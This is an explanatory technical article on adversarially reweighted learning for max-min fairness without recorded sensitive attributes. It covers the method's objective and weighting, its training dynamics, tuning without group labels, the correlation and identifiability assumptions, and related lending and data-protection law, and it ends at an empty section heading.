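# Adversarially reweighted learning when sensitive attributes are unobserved: the correlation assumption and its consequences

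## Unfair models when the sensitive attributes are not recorded

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains a machine learning model to work better for disadvantaged groups when the training data do not record who belongs to which group. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues at Google Research proposed it in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020). Most methods in algorithmic fairness start from a dataset that records a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, and adjust the model until its performance across the groups looks acceptable. In ARL, a second model, the adversary, is trained to find regions of the data where the main model performs poorly and give the people there more weight in training. This helps the intended groups only to the extent that group membership is correlated with what the data do record.

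### What an average loss can hide

In supervised training, a model learns from examples that each pair some features *x* (a loan applicant's income and debts, say) with a known label *y* (whether the applicant repaid). The model *h* turns the features into a probability, and a loss function ℓ measures how far that probability is from the true label. ARL uses cross-entropy, the common choice for yes-or-no labels. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 3.0 when it is 0.05.

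Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all *n* examples. The technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM):

$$h_{\text{avg}} = \arg\min_{h}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Every example counts equally here, so a group counts in proportion to its size. In an invented example, a lender has records on 1,000 past applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and must choose among three models.

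| | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Average over everyone | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.70 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Model 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 |

ERM selects model 1 because its overall average loss is the lowest. But the average loss for the 100 applicants in group B is 0.90, which is worse than the 0.69 a model would get by giving every applicant a probability of 50 percent. Model 2 lowers group B's loss by 0.40 and raises group A's by only 0.05. ERM still rejects it, because 100 × 0.40 is less than 900 × 0.05. If group B made up 12 percent of the applicants instead of 10, ERM would select model 2. It would also select model 2 on the original data if the lender counted each group-B applicant 1.25 times. Reweighting methods work by changing applicants' weights in this way.

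A group can have a high loss because it has few training examples. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) adds that the task may be harder for some groups, for instance because the recorded features predict their labels less well. Giving a group more weight can help when it is underrepresented, but cannot add information that the features lack.

### Measuring performance with AUC

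Lahoti and colleagues train on loss but report their results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two applicants who repaid have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who defaulted have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the applicant who repaid scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

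AUC is preferable to accuracy because accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of people with a given label. If 90 percent of applicants repay, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 90 percent accurate but has an AUC of 0.5. Lahoti and colleagues note that AUC also does not depend on where the lender sets the cut-off for approval.

That last property is a drawback when measuring fairness, because a group's AUC compares its members only with one another. If everyone in group B has the same amount subtracted from their score, the group's AUC doesn't change, but fewer of its members clear a common cut-off. A higher AUC for the worst-off group therefore means better ranking within that group, but not necessarily a fair share of approvals.

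AUC is also awkward to train on directly. It jumps whenever two scores swap places, while gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so training uses loss instead. Lower loss usually means higher AUC, but the model with the lowest worst-group loss may not have the highest worst-group AUC.

### Max-min fairness, and the objective when groups are known

Max-min fairness means making a model perform as well as possible for the worst-off group, even if gaps between groups remain. Parity means shrinking those gaps, and a model can achieve this by performing worse for the groups it used to serve well.

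Model 3 in the table has perfect parity, but both groups are worse off under it than under model 2. Abernethy and colleagues note that writers in law and ethics have long criticized this outcome as "leveling down". Lahoti and colleagues make a similar argument about medicine and face recognition, where it is hard to defend making a system worse for one group to match another. The argument is weaker when a model is used to allocate something scarce, like jobs or loans, because the gap between groups may itself be the harm.

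The max-min idea goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the least advantaged fare under them. But the label "Rawlsian" does not reliably indicate what a paper optimizes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes Rawlsian fairness as helping the worst-off group but formalizes it as minimizing the variance of utility across groups. That formula expresses parity as defined above, and Model 3 satisfies it because its variance is zero.

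Write *L*ₛ(*h*) for the average loss of model *h* on the members of group *s*. With known groups, the max-min objective is

$$h_{\max} = \arg\min_{h}\ \max_{s}\ L_s(h)$$

For each candidate model, compute the loss in every group and keep the largest; then choose the model for which this largest loss is smallest. In the table the largest losses are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.60, so the objective selects model 2. An equivalent form puts a weight λₛ on each group:

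$$\min_{h}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{s} \lambda_s L_s(h), \qquad \lambda_s \ge 0,\quad \sum_s \lambda_s = 1$$

The two forms are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on its largest term. The second form describes a game in which one player picks the model to lower the weighted loss and the other picks the weights to raise it. ARL keeps this structure but changes how the second player assigns weights.

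The game is not hard to solve when the groups are known. Abernethy and colleagues' simplest algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the highest loss under the current model, draws an example from that group, and updates the model on it. For losses that are convex in the model's parameters, as in logistic regression but not in neural networks in general, they prove that the expected worst-group loss approaches the best attainable value. The optimization error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* updates, and a further error depends on how many examples the smallest group has.

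They also note an objection to the whole approach. If one group is so hard to predict that it has the highest loss under every model, then training optimizes for that group alone, without regard to everyone else, perhaps for very little gain. To remedy this, they blend each group's data with data from the full population, using a parameter that sets how far to move back toward ordinary training.

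All of this requires *s*. Without a group label for each example nobody can compute *L*ₛ, and the algorithm stops at its first step.

### Why the attribute is missing

US consumer lenders often have no record of sensitive attributes because the law forbids collecting them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars creditors from asking for or collecting an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex (12 CFR 1002.5). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s guide for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), lists the main exceptions, which include a lender's tests of its own compliance and the monitoring of credit secured by real estate. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, mortgage lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must generally collect race, ethnicity and sex. Mortgage lenders can therefore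 often compute their models' loss for each group, which credit card issuers ordinarily cannot do.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion or trade union membership. People also withhold sensitive information themselves. Wang and colleagues mention respondents who omit their gender in health surveys, and job applicants who withhold it in fields dominated by the other sex because they expect discrimination. The second case is a bigger problem for anyone relying on the answers people do give, because those who most fear discrimination are the most likely to be missing from the data.

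Sometimes the attribute is missing because nobody thought to record it. Wang and colleagues give the example of classifiers that flag toxic comments, where the writer's dialect may matter more than any standard demographic category. A developer who had planned only for race and sex would not have recorded dialect. The group a model fails may also be defined by a combination of attributes, only some of which are recorded. For example, a model may fail some women, or some older women, who can't be identified from sex and age alone.

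Both bodies of law changed in 2026, though neither change supplies the missing attributes. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule proposed in November 2025 and issued in April 2026, keeps the bar on collection but removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking lending practice could be unlawful because of its results. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), and two civil rights and community development groups sued to overturn it in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Lenders under this statute now have less legal reason to look for disparities that they already could not easily measure. The rule's commentary still prohibits proxies designed to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristic. That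 wording might conceivably cover a method meant to help protected groups through correlated features, although ARL targets high loss and does not single out any group. In Europe, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) loosened the rules on using sensitive data. The AI Act had let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias; a new Article 4a replaces that provision and extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. Lawmakers kept the test of strict necessity, which the Commission had wanted to relax, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 4a also applies only where other data cannot be used effectively for this purpose, so a developer with a method that worked without sensitive attributes would find it harder to justify collecting them.

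### Why leaving the attribute out does not make a model fair

Wang and colleagues call the view that a model is fair if it does not explicitly use sensitive attributes "fairness under unawareness". The usual objection is that other features carry the same information. For example, race is correlated with zip code (Lahoti and colleagues), so a model can treat people differently by race without receiving race as an input.

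But a model can perform worse on a group even when it has no proxy for group membership. Lahoti and colleagues illustrate this with a plot of orange and green points. Within either color, a classifier can separate the positive from the negative examples well. A classifier trained by ERM on all the points, without the colors, makes more of its errors on the green ones.

A model can be unfair to a group even when it has no information about who belongs to that group. Suppose a lender has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and knows only each applicant's score, which is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups. In group A, everyone who scores above 5 would repay. In group B, everyone who scores above 3 would, perhaps because the score misses some of their income. The lender cannot tell the groups apart, so it must use one cut-off for everyone, and a cut-off of 5 produces the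 fewest errors. It misjudges 20 of the 1,000 applicants, which makes the model 98 percent accurate. All 20 are in group B, and they make up 29 percent of the members of that group who would have repaid.

Max-min fairness would put the cut-off at 4, where each group has an error rate of 10 percent. This halves group B's rate from 20 percent, but total errors rise from 20 to 100, and 90 of them are now in group A. A lender who could see the group could avoid this large increase by using separate cut-offs, which would produce no errors, though the law might not allow them.

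The example also contains the kind of pattern that ARL tries to use. The people whom the first cut-off misclassifies all have scores between 3 and 5 and the label "repaid". The score and label are enough to identify that region without knowing the groups, and everyone in it belongs to group B. Real data rarely contain a region that matches one group so exactly.

### The three datasets

Most of the evidence on ARL comes from three public datasets that fairness researchers have used for years:

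- **Adult** holds US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000 a year.
- **LSAC** holds records of US law students, and the task is to predict who passes the bar exam (Lahoti and colleagues list it under law school admission).
- **COMPAS** holds records of criminal defendants in Florida, and the task is to predict who will be rearrested within two years.

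All three datasets do record sensitive attributes, so researchers can use them to test a method meant for data without any. Lahoti and colleagues removed the attributes for training, validation and testing, and used them only to compute the AUC for each group. Their main measure is the lowest of these, AUC(min). They report the AUC of the smallest group separately, since that group may not be the one with the lowest AUC. A credit card issuer under Regulation B does not have these attributes for its applicants, so it could not run this check on them outside a self-test.

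## How the adversary reweights the training data

With known groups, max-min training puts a weight on each group. ARL has no groups to weight, so it gives each training example a weight of its own, and a second model computes that weight from the example's features and label. The main model *h*, or learner, has parameters θ. The adversary *f*, with parameters φ, takes one person's features and true label and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Lahoti and colleagues convert these outputs into weights with the formula

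$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\cdot\frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_\phi(x_j, y_j)}$$

and train both models on a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, \ell(h_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The loss ℓ is again cross-entropy. As in the game with known groups, the learner minimizes the weighted loss and the adversary maximizes it. The adversary can raise the loss only by moving weight toward examples the learner gets wrong.

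### The training loop

The two models take turns. In its simplest form, with one update each per turn, the loop is:

1. Draw a batch of *n* examples.
2. Run the learner on each *x* and compute the losses ℓᵢ.
3. Run the adversary on each pair (*x*, *y*) and compute the weights λᵢ from the formula.
4. Holding the weights fixed, change θ by one gradient step that lowers the weighted loss.
5. Recompute the losses with the new θ. Holding them fixed, change φ by one gradient step that raises the weighted loss.
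6. Return to step 1 until training stops.

Without the recomputation in step 5, the two models would train jointly, an option that a NeurIPS reviewer raised with Lahoti and colleagues. Step 5 is also easy to implement incorrectly. The gradient has to pass through the sum in the denominator of λ as well as the numerator. If the code treats the sum as a constant, raising any output always increases the adversary's objective, so every *f* drifts toward 1 and the weights become equal again.

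After training, the developer discards the adversary because it requires the true label as an input, and nobody knows yet whether a new applicant will repay.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reweights fixed groups to adapt large pretrained models to a particular table of data. It clusters the training examples within each label and treats the clusters as groups. At each step it computes every cluster's average loss, multiplies the cluster's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model. This procedure stores one weight for each cluster. ARL instead stores a function that assigns the weights, so its high-weight region can move after every update, and two people with similar features and the same label get similar weights.

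### Why the weights have this form

Without limits on the weights, the objective has no maximum, because multiplying every λ by a larger number always raises the weighted loss. Dividing by the sum of the outputs removes this option. Only the ratios between outputs now matter, so outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same weights as 0.09 and 0.01. The division also fixes the total weight in a batch at 2*n*, which keeps the gradients from exploding. (Lahoti and colleagues describe the step as centering the output, but the formula divides by the mean and does not subtract it.)

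The adversary's last step is a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so its outputs are never negative. A negative weight would reward the learner for a wrong prediction. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the learner could keep lowering the objective indefinitely by growing more confident in the wrong answer.

An example with a weight of zero would drop out of training, so the method adds 1 to every weight. The smallest possible weight is therefore 1, and the largest is 1 + *n*, which one example would get if the adversary's output were zero for all the others. This upper bound is loose for a batch of several hundred.

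### Half of the weight never moves

Substituting the formula for λ into the objective and dividing by *n* gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lambda_i \ell_i \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell_i}_{\text{average loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\sum_i f_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i f_i}}_{f\text{-weighted average loss}}$$

ERM minimizes the average loss. The *f*-weighted average is the loss in a hypothetical population where each person counts in proportion to the adversary's output for them. Each average has a total weight of *n*, so half of the combined weight stays uniform whatever the adversary does.

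If the adversary outputs the same number for every example, each weight is 2 and the objective is twice the average loss. ARL is then ordinary training with a doubled gradient, which matters when comparing the two at the same learning rate.

Because of the fixed half, ARL also does not optimize purely for the worst-off. Suppose a change to the learner lowers the loss in the upweighted region by 0.05 and raises the average loss by 0.06. The change would improve the max-min objective for known groups but worsen ARL's objective by 0.01. Abernethy and colleagues blend group data with population data for a similar reason, but they leave the proportion adjustable. A developer could adjust it in ARL by multiplying the *f* term in the weight formula by a constant other than 1.

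For example, the learner might do badly on two people in a batch of ten and well on the other eight. If the adversary has partly learned to tell these groups apart, it might output 0.9 for each of the two and 0.1 for each of the eight, for a sum of 2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.6.

| | Loss | *f* | Weight | Share of total weight | Share under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1 + 10 × 0.9/2.6 = 4.46 | 45% | 20% |
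| Eight people | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 + 10 × 0.1/2.6 = 1.38 | 55% | 80% |

The average loss is (2 × 1.2 + 8 × 0.2)/10 = 0.40. The *f*-weighted average is (2 × 0.9 × 1.2 + 8 × 0.1 × 0.2)/2.6 = 0.89. The objective is the sum of these averages, 1.29. It would be 0.80 if the adversary's output were the same for all ten examples.

On the adversary's next turn, the gradient for each output is proportional to that person's loss minus the *f*-weighted average loss of 0.89. This difference is positive for the two people and negative for the eight, so the update raises the two people's outputs above 0.9 and lowers the others below 0.1. Someone with a loss of 0.6, well above the overall average, would also lose weight. The adversary keeps narrowing its region toward the highest losses it can separate from the rest. If its outputs reached 1 and 0, the weights would be 6 and 1, the two people would hold 60 percent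 of the total weight, and the objective would be 1.60.

### Why the weights cluster near 1 and 4

Lahoti and colleagues found that on the Adult data the trained weights cluster near 1 and near 4. The formula produces two weights if the adversary outputs 1 for a share *p* of the examples and 0 for the rest. The outputs then sum to *pn*, so the weight is 1 + 1/*p* for examples with output 1 and 1 for the others. A weight of 4 means that *p* is one third, so the adversary had upweighted about a third of the training examples, and they held about two thirds of the total weight.

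The region that the adversary gives high weights is very broad for a method meant to find small disadvantaged groups. Most of it consists of people with incomes above $50,000, who make up 23 percent of the data. Lahoti and colleagues report high weights for all of them, including those the learner classified correctly.

The weight depends on the share of the data that the region covers, so it need not be 4. A region covering 10 percent would have a weight of 11, and one covering 2 percent would have a weight of 51.

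### What the alternation does

The earlier example of a lender who knows only each applicant's score shows how the two models interact. The applicants who score between 3 and 5 are 180 people from group A, who would default, and 20 from group B, who would repay. A flexible learner trained by ERM gives all 200 a 10 percent probability of repaying, because 10 percent of them would repay. The loss is 0.11 for each of the 180 who would default and 2.30 for each of the 20 who would repay.

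The adversary can isolate those 20 people by score and label. Because they are 2 percent of the data, each person's weight can rise to 51. Their total weight is then 1,020, against 180 for the defaulters, and a learner trained to completion on these weights raises the predicted probability to 1,020/1,200, or 85 percent. The defaulters now have the higher loss, 1.90, so the adversary shifts its weight to them (6.6 each), and the learner's predicted probability falls to 2 percent. If each model trained to completion on every turn, the prediction would swing between 85 and 2 percent forever.

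The game is balanced when the learner predicts 50 percent for all 200 people. Both sets of people then have a loss of 0.69, and the adversary gains nothing by giving either set more weight. Small alternating steps can bring the models near this point, though Lahoti and colleagues do not prove that they reach it. Group B's loss would be much lower there, but the learner would achieve this by making its predictions less certain for everyone, since it cannot distinguish the 20 from the 180.

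Wang and colleagues cite Chakrabarti's related argument that ARL may struggle to track every subgroup because patterns of unfairness vary across training phases and datasets. In the lender example, a single update can move the adversary's weight from one group to the other, so the result depends on when training stops.

### What the adversary takes as input

In standard ARL, the adversary takes both the features and the label as input. The label is essential in the lender example because scores have the same distribution in both groups. Group B makes up 10 percent of the people at every score, so no weighting by score alone can raise its share of the weight above 10 percent. If the adversary also uses the label, it can upweight people with scores below 5 who repaid, which raises group B's share to 55 percent. Variants that included the label also generally performed better in Lahoti and colleagues'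 comparison of inputs, covered in a later section.

The adversary and the learner can use different features. If a dataset records some sensitive attributes, the adversary can take them as inputs while the learner does not. Lahoti and colleagues suggest this for cases where a developer has several demographic columns but does not know which combination of them needs attention. Training with an adversary that took only those columns would be almost the same as max-min training with known groups, except that half of the weight stays uniform.

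Images need an extra step because a simple adversary can learn little from individual pixels. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) applied ARL to face photographs by using feature embeddings from already trained networks as the input. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image before making its prediction. The adversary can then separate people only by what the embedding preserves, and a network trained for another task may have discarded the relevant differences. ARL did worse than the paper's own method, and the choice of embedding may be part of the reason.

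### How expressive the adversary should be

Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary performed best on their small datasets. It has one coefficient per feature, one for the label and a constant:

$$f_\phi(x, y) = \sigma(w \cdot x + v\,y + b)$$

where σ is the sigmoid. A deeper network could mark out finer regions but might overfit to outliers. One NeurIPS reviewer suspected that this was why the linear version won, and suggested plotting the regions that adversaries of different complexity pick out.

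A linear adversary can make the weight either rise or fall as a feature increases, but not both. It can upweight older people or younger people, but not those between 30 and 40, unless the developer splits age into bands. It also cannot make a feature's effect depend on the label. If a lender's model wrongly rejects some low-scoring applicants and wrongly accepts some high-scoring ones, a linear adversary has to upweight these two kinds of error in turn. To upweight just these errors at once, a low score would have to raise the weight for people who repaid and lower it for people who defaulted. Adding the product of score and label as an input would remove this limit and keep the adversary simple.

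Linearity restricts the shape of the region but not how small it can be. A sigmoid behaves like an exponential when all its outputs are close to zero, so the ratios between outputs can become very large. Even a linear adversary can therefore put nearly all of its half of the weight on a few extreme examples if it trains long enough.

Preprocessing matters more for a linear adversary than for a deep one. Lahoti and colleagues give each category of a categorical feature its own 0-or-1 column, which lets the adversary assign a separate coefficient to every occupation or marital status. They also rescale features to zero mean and unit variance, so that a column measured in dollars does not outweigh one measured in years.

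### The learner, batch size and learning rate

The learner in these experiments is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU activation). The learner needs enough capacity to improve in the upweighted region without getting much worse elsewhere. But if it can memorize the training set, its loss falls toward zero on every training example, and the adversary can no longer use the losses to identify regions where the learner performs poorly.

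Unlike in ordinary training, batch size can change how much weight a person gets in ARL. Lahoti and colleagues allow the normalization to run over the dataset or the current batch, and in the second case a person's weight depends on who else is in the batch. Suppose the adversary gives high scores to a region containing 2 percent of the data. With batches of 32, about 52 percent of batches contain nobody from the region, and the adversary's half of the weight goes to other people. If a batch contains one member of the region, that person's weight is up to 33, and if it contains two, each gets up to 17. With batches of 512, there are about ten members each time and the weight stays near the full-data value of 51. Small batches therefore make the reweighting noisier and weaker for small groups.

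Lahoti and colleagues tried every combination of batch sizes 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 with learning rates 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 2 and 5. An implementation can also give the learner and the adversary separate learning rates. If the adversary's rate is too low, the weights stay close to 2 for everyone, and the result is ordinary training with extra computation. If it is too high, the swings in the lender example become more likely. TomFrederik's *Reproducibility Project* independently implements ARL in the machine learning library PyTorch. It includes a grid search, which can take several hours, and the settings the search selected.

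### Tuning without group labels

Choosing among these 30 combinations by performance for the worst-off group would require the missing group labels, so Lahoti and colleagues used overall AUC instead. They set aside 30 percent of each dataset for the final test and split the rest into five parts. For each combination, they trained on four parts and measured AUC on the fifth, rotating through all five, and they kept the combination with the best average. This takes 150 training runs for each method and dataset, none of which uses group membership.

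Tuning by overall AUC is fair for a method that assumes no group labels, but overall AUC has the same weakness as average loss because most of the pairs it compares come from the largest groups. If a setting helps a group that makes up 2 percent of the data but slightly worsens the ranking of everyone else, a developer tuning by overall AUC will probably reject it. The final model can therefore lose some of the benefit that the adversary created during training.

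Choosing a model without group labels always depends on a guess about what the groups look like, much as ARL's training does. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) points out that for any classifier that makes at least one mistake, putting the people it misclassifies in a group of their own gives a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Some rules for deciding when to stop training without group labels work much better than others. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. On six of the datasets, they compared the worst-group accuracy under each rule with that of an "oracle" that uses group labels to stop at the best moment.

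| Stop training when this is best on validation data | Worst-group accuracy lost against the oracle (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 2.7 |
| Difference in accuracy between classes | 2.7 |
| F1 score (a blend of precision and recall) on the worst class | 5.1 |
| Overall AUC | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy can be computed from the labels that training already uses, because a class here is a set of people with the same label, such as everyone who repaid. Using it as the criterion lost far less than using overall AUC, as Lahoti and colleagues do. The loss from using overall AUC ranged from 3.2 points on a cats-versus-dogs task to 12.2 points on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

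These numbers do not transfer directly to ARL, which was not among the 20 algorithms. Yang and colleagues also measure accuracy, so some of the 8.4 points may come from badly placed cut-offs, which would not lower the within-group AUC that Lahoti and colleagues report. Worst-class accuracy also tracks worst-group accuracy more closely when researchers define groups by combining an attribute with the label, as is common in this field. Every group then lies inside a single class, so a class with low accuracy must contain a group with low accuracy. The link is weaker for groups defined by race and sex alone, because they contain people with both labels. Still, anyone tuning ARL could compute worst-class accuracy alongside overall AUC with little extra computation, and a large disagreement between the two would be a reason to look more closely.

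A more elaborate approach estimates the groups on the validation data. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) starts from a reference model known to be biased and sorts the validation examples into cells by their true label and that model's prediction. It then averages a candidate model's accuracy over the cells, so a small cell counts as much as a large one. In the lender example, with the cut-off at 5 as the reference model, one cell would contain exactly the 20 people from group B who were wrongly turned down.

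Kim and colleagues select models by worst-group accuracy over their estimated clusters. On Adult, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 68 percent, compared with 49 percent for the pretrained model they started from. This comparison does not separate the effect of the selection rule from that of the training method. Their test groups are also defined by both an attribute and the label. Because they build clusters separately within each label, the clusters already match the label part of that definition.

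Many published results for methods that train without group labels still depend on those labels to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that it used group annotations to select the final version of every method it compared, including those that train without them. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) cites an earlier finding that worst-group accuracy falls by 10 to 25 percent when researchers instead stop training at the best average validation accuracy. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) found that many methods that infer groups do worse than ERM on CelebA when group labels are not used for selection. Lahoti and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning ARL without group labels, as a real user would have to.

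Even when a developer has group labels for a validation set, tuning on the single worst group is not always the best choice. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) introduced image datasets with up to 144 groups and found that worst-group accuracy becomes a noisy target as the number of groups grows, because one small or unusual group can determine the score. In a test of one balancing method on texture images with 16 or more groups, tuning on the average of the three worst groups gave better worst-group accuracy than tuning on the worst group alone. With 64 groups, even tuning on overall accuracy did slightly better than tuning on the worst group.

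## What the correlation assumption requires

In the lender example, the adversary can isolate the 20 wrongly rejected applicants from their scores and labels. Lahoti and colleagues hypothesize that real data is similar, in that membership in the unobserved groups is correlated with the recorded features and labels. Later in the paper they make a stronger assumption, that the groups are "computationally identifiable". They add that they can make no claim about improving the model for a group if the features and labels contain no signal about it.

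Assuming that a group is correlated with the data is much weaker than assuming that it can be identified from them. Race and sex are usually correlated with the data without being identifiable from them.

### From correlation to computational identifiability

ARL requires group membership to be statistically dependent on the features and label, meaning that the probability of belonging to the group differs between some combinations of them. Correlation in the literal sense is too strict a condition, because dependent variables can have zero correlation. Suppose that applicants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and that group B consists of everyone between 38 and 42. Age then determines membership completely, but the correlation between the two is zero because members and non-members have the same average age.

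Computational identifiability is a much stricter condition. Lahoti and colleagues define a group as computationally identifiable if some function *f*(*x*, *y*) in a given family of functions that return 0 or 1, such as all small decision trees, returns 1 for every member of the group and 0 for everyone else. A simple rule about age can identify the people between 38 and 42 in this way. No function can identify group B in the original lender example, because 80 of its 100 members have scores and labels that are just as common in group A. Groups defined by race or sex in census records also fail to meet the condition, since two people with otherwise identical records can differ in either. ARL's adversary outputs numbers between 0 and 1 and can work with an imperfect rule, but the definition doesn't specify how imperfect the rule may be.

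The term "computationally identifiable" comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017). A model is calibrated if, among people given a 30 percent probability, about 30 percent turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. If a lender's model has to be calibrated only for a few large groups, it can give every member of a group that group's average, which hurts the members who are very likely to repay. Requiring calibration for every possible subset would take essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore propose multicalibration, which requires calibration for every large enough subset that a limited computation can pick out from people's data, such as a subset defined by a combination of four attributes.

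Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, applied a similar idea to approval rates and error rates, using a game between a learner and an auditor. Their example is a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women. Their auditor finds such subgroups by searching over functions of the sensitive attributes, so it needs those attributes as input.

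Only Kearns and colleagues assume that the sensitive attributes are among the inputs, although Lahoti and colleagues attribute that assumption to this whole line of work. The subsets in multicalibration need not depend on sensitive attributes, and Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, withheld race and sex from their auditor. They started with a classifier that predicts sex from face photographs and was wrong for 39.8 percent of the dark-skinned women in a test set. Their auditor searched for image features that predicted these and other errors, and correcting the classifier's predictions where those features indicated errors reduced the error rate for dark-skinned women to 12.5 percent. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou expect the method to work as long as some features are correlated with the hidden categories, the same assumption that ARL relied on two years later. The labeled photographs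 they used for auditing came from a collection balanced by sex and skin tone, an advantage that many developers lack.

ARL also differs from multicalibration in using the label to define groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define groups by what is known before the outcome, and argue that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on a group that can only be identified afterwards. In their example, an algorithm predicts an 80 percent chance of rain in a city on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The forecasts look poor for the two dry days, but nothing distinguished those days in advance. An ARL adversary, which is given the outcome, could identify those two days and upweight them. Similarly, the adversary can easily identify the 20 wrongly rejected applicants, but the learner cannot tell them from the 180 defaulters with the same scores.

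### A group's loss as a weighted average of everyone's

The assumption becomes exact once a group's loss is written in terms of the recorded data. Lahoti and colleagues do not give the following derivation, but it needs only the definition of conditional probability. For a group *s*, define

$$r_s(x,y) = \frac{P(S=s \mid x,y)}{P(S=s)}$$

This ratio measures how overrepresented the group is among people with features *x* and label *y*. A value of 2 means the group is twice as common there as in the whole population. The average of *r* over everyone is 1.

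If the model uses only *x*, its loss on a person depends only on that person's *x* and *y*. Writing ℓ for this loss, the group's average loss is

$$L_s(h) = \frac{E[\mathbf{1}\{S=s\}\,\ell]}{P(S=s)} = \frac{E[P(S=s \mid X,Y)\,\ell]}{P(S=s)} = E[r_s(X,Y)\,\ell]$$

The middle step averages over people who share the same *x* and *y*, and it works because they all have the same loss. Subtracting the overall average loss *L*(*h*) gives

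$$L_s(h) - L(h) = E[r_s\,\ell] - E[r_s]\,E[\ell] = \mathrm{Cov}(r_s, \ell)$$

A group therefore has a higher loss than average exactly when the model's losses tend to be higher where the group is overrepresented. If the lender in the example uses a cut-off of 5 and each error counts as a loss of 1, the data fall into three regions.

| Region | Share of applicants | Share of the region in group B | *r* for group B | Loss |
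|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 3 to 5, repaid | 2% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| Score 3 to 5, defaulted | 18% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All other scores | 80% | 10% | 1 | 0 |

Group B's error rate is 0.02 × 10 × 1 = 0.20. The overall rate is 0.02, so the covariance is 0.18.

The closest published result is in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018). They estimate how often lenders approve applicants of each race when race is not recorded. They weight each applicant by the probability of belonging to that race, given proxies such as surname and address. They prove that the estimate is wrong to the extent that race and approval are still related among people with the same proxies. In ARL, the loss takes the place of approval, and the features and label are the proxies. Everyone with the same features and label has the same loss, so the loss cannot vary with group membership among them,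 and the error disappears.

The estimate is wrong again if the weights don't depend on the label. Group B makes up 10 percent of applicants at every score, so weighting by score alone gives an estimated error rate of 2 percent for group B, when the true rate is 20 percent.

Chen and colleagues also show that rounding a probability to a yes or no can distort the measured gap between groups. In their example, a lender approves everyone in a high-income neighborhood and nobody in a low-income one. One race makes up 70 percent of the first neighborhood and 30 percent of the second, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. Assigning each applicant to the majority race of their neighborhood gives a gap of 100 points, while weighting by probability gives the correct 40. The yes-or-no definition of computational identifiability has the same weakness when groups overlap.

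### How large a gap the data allow

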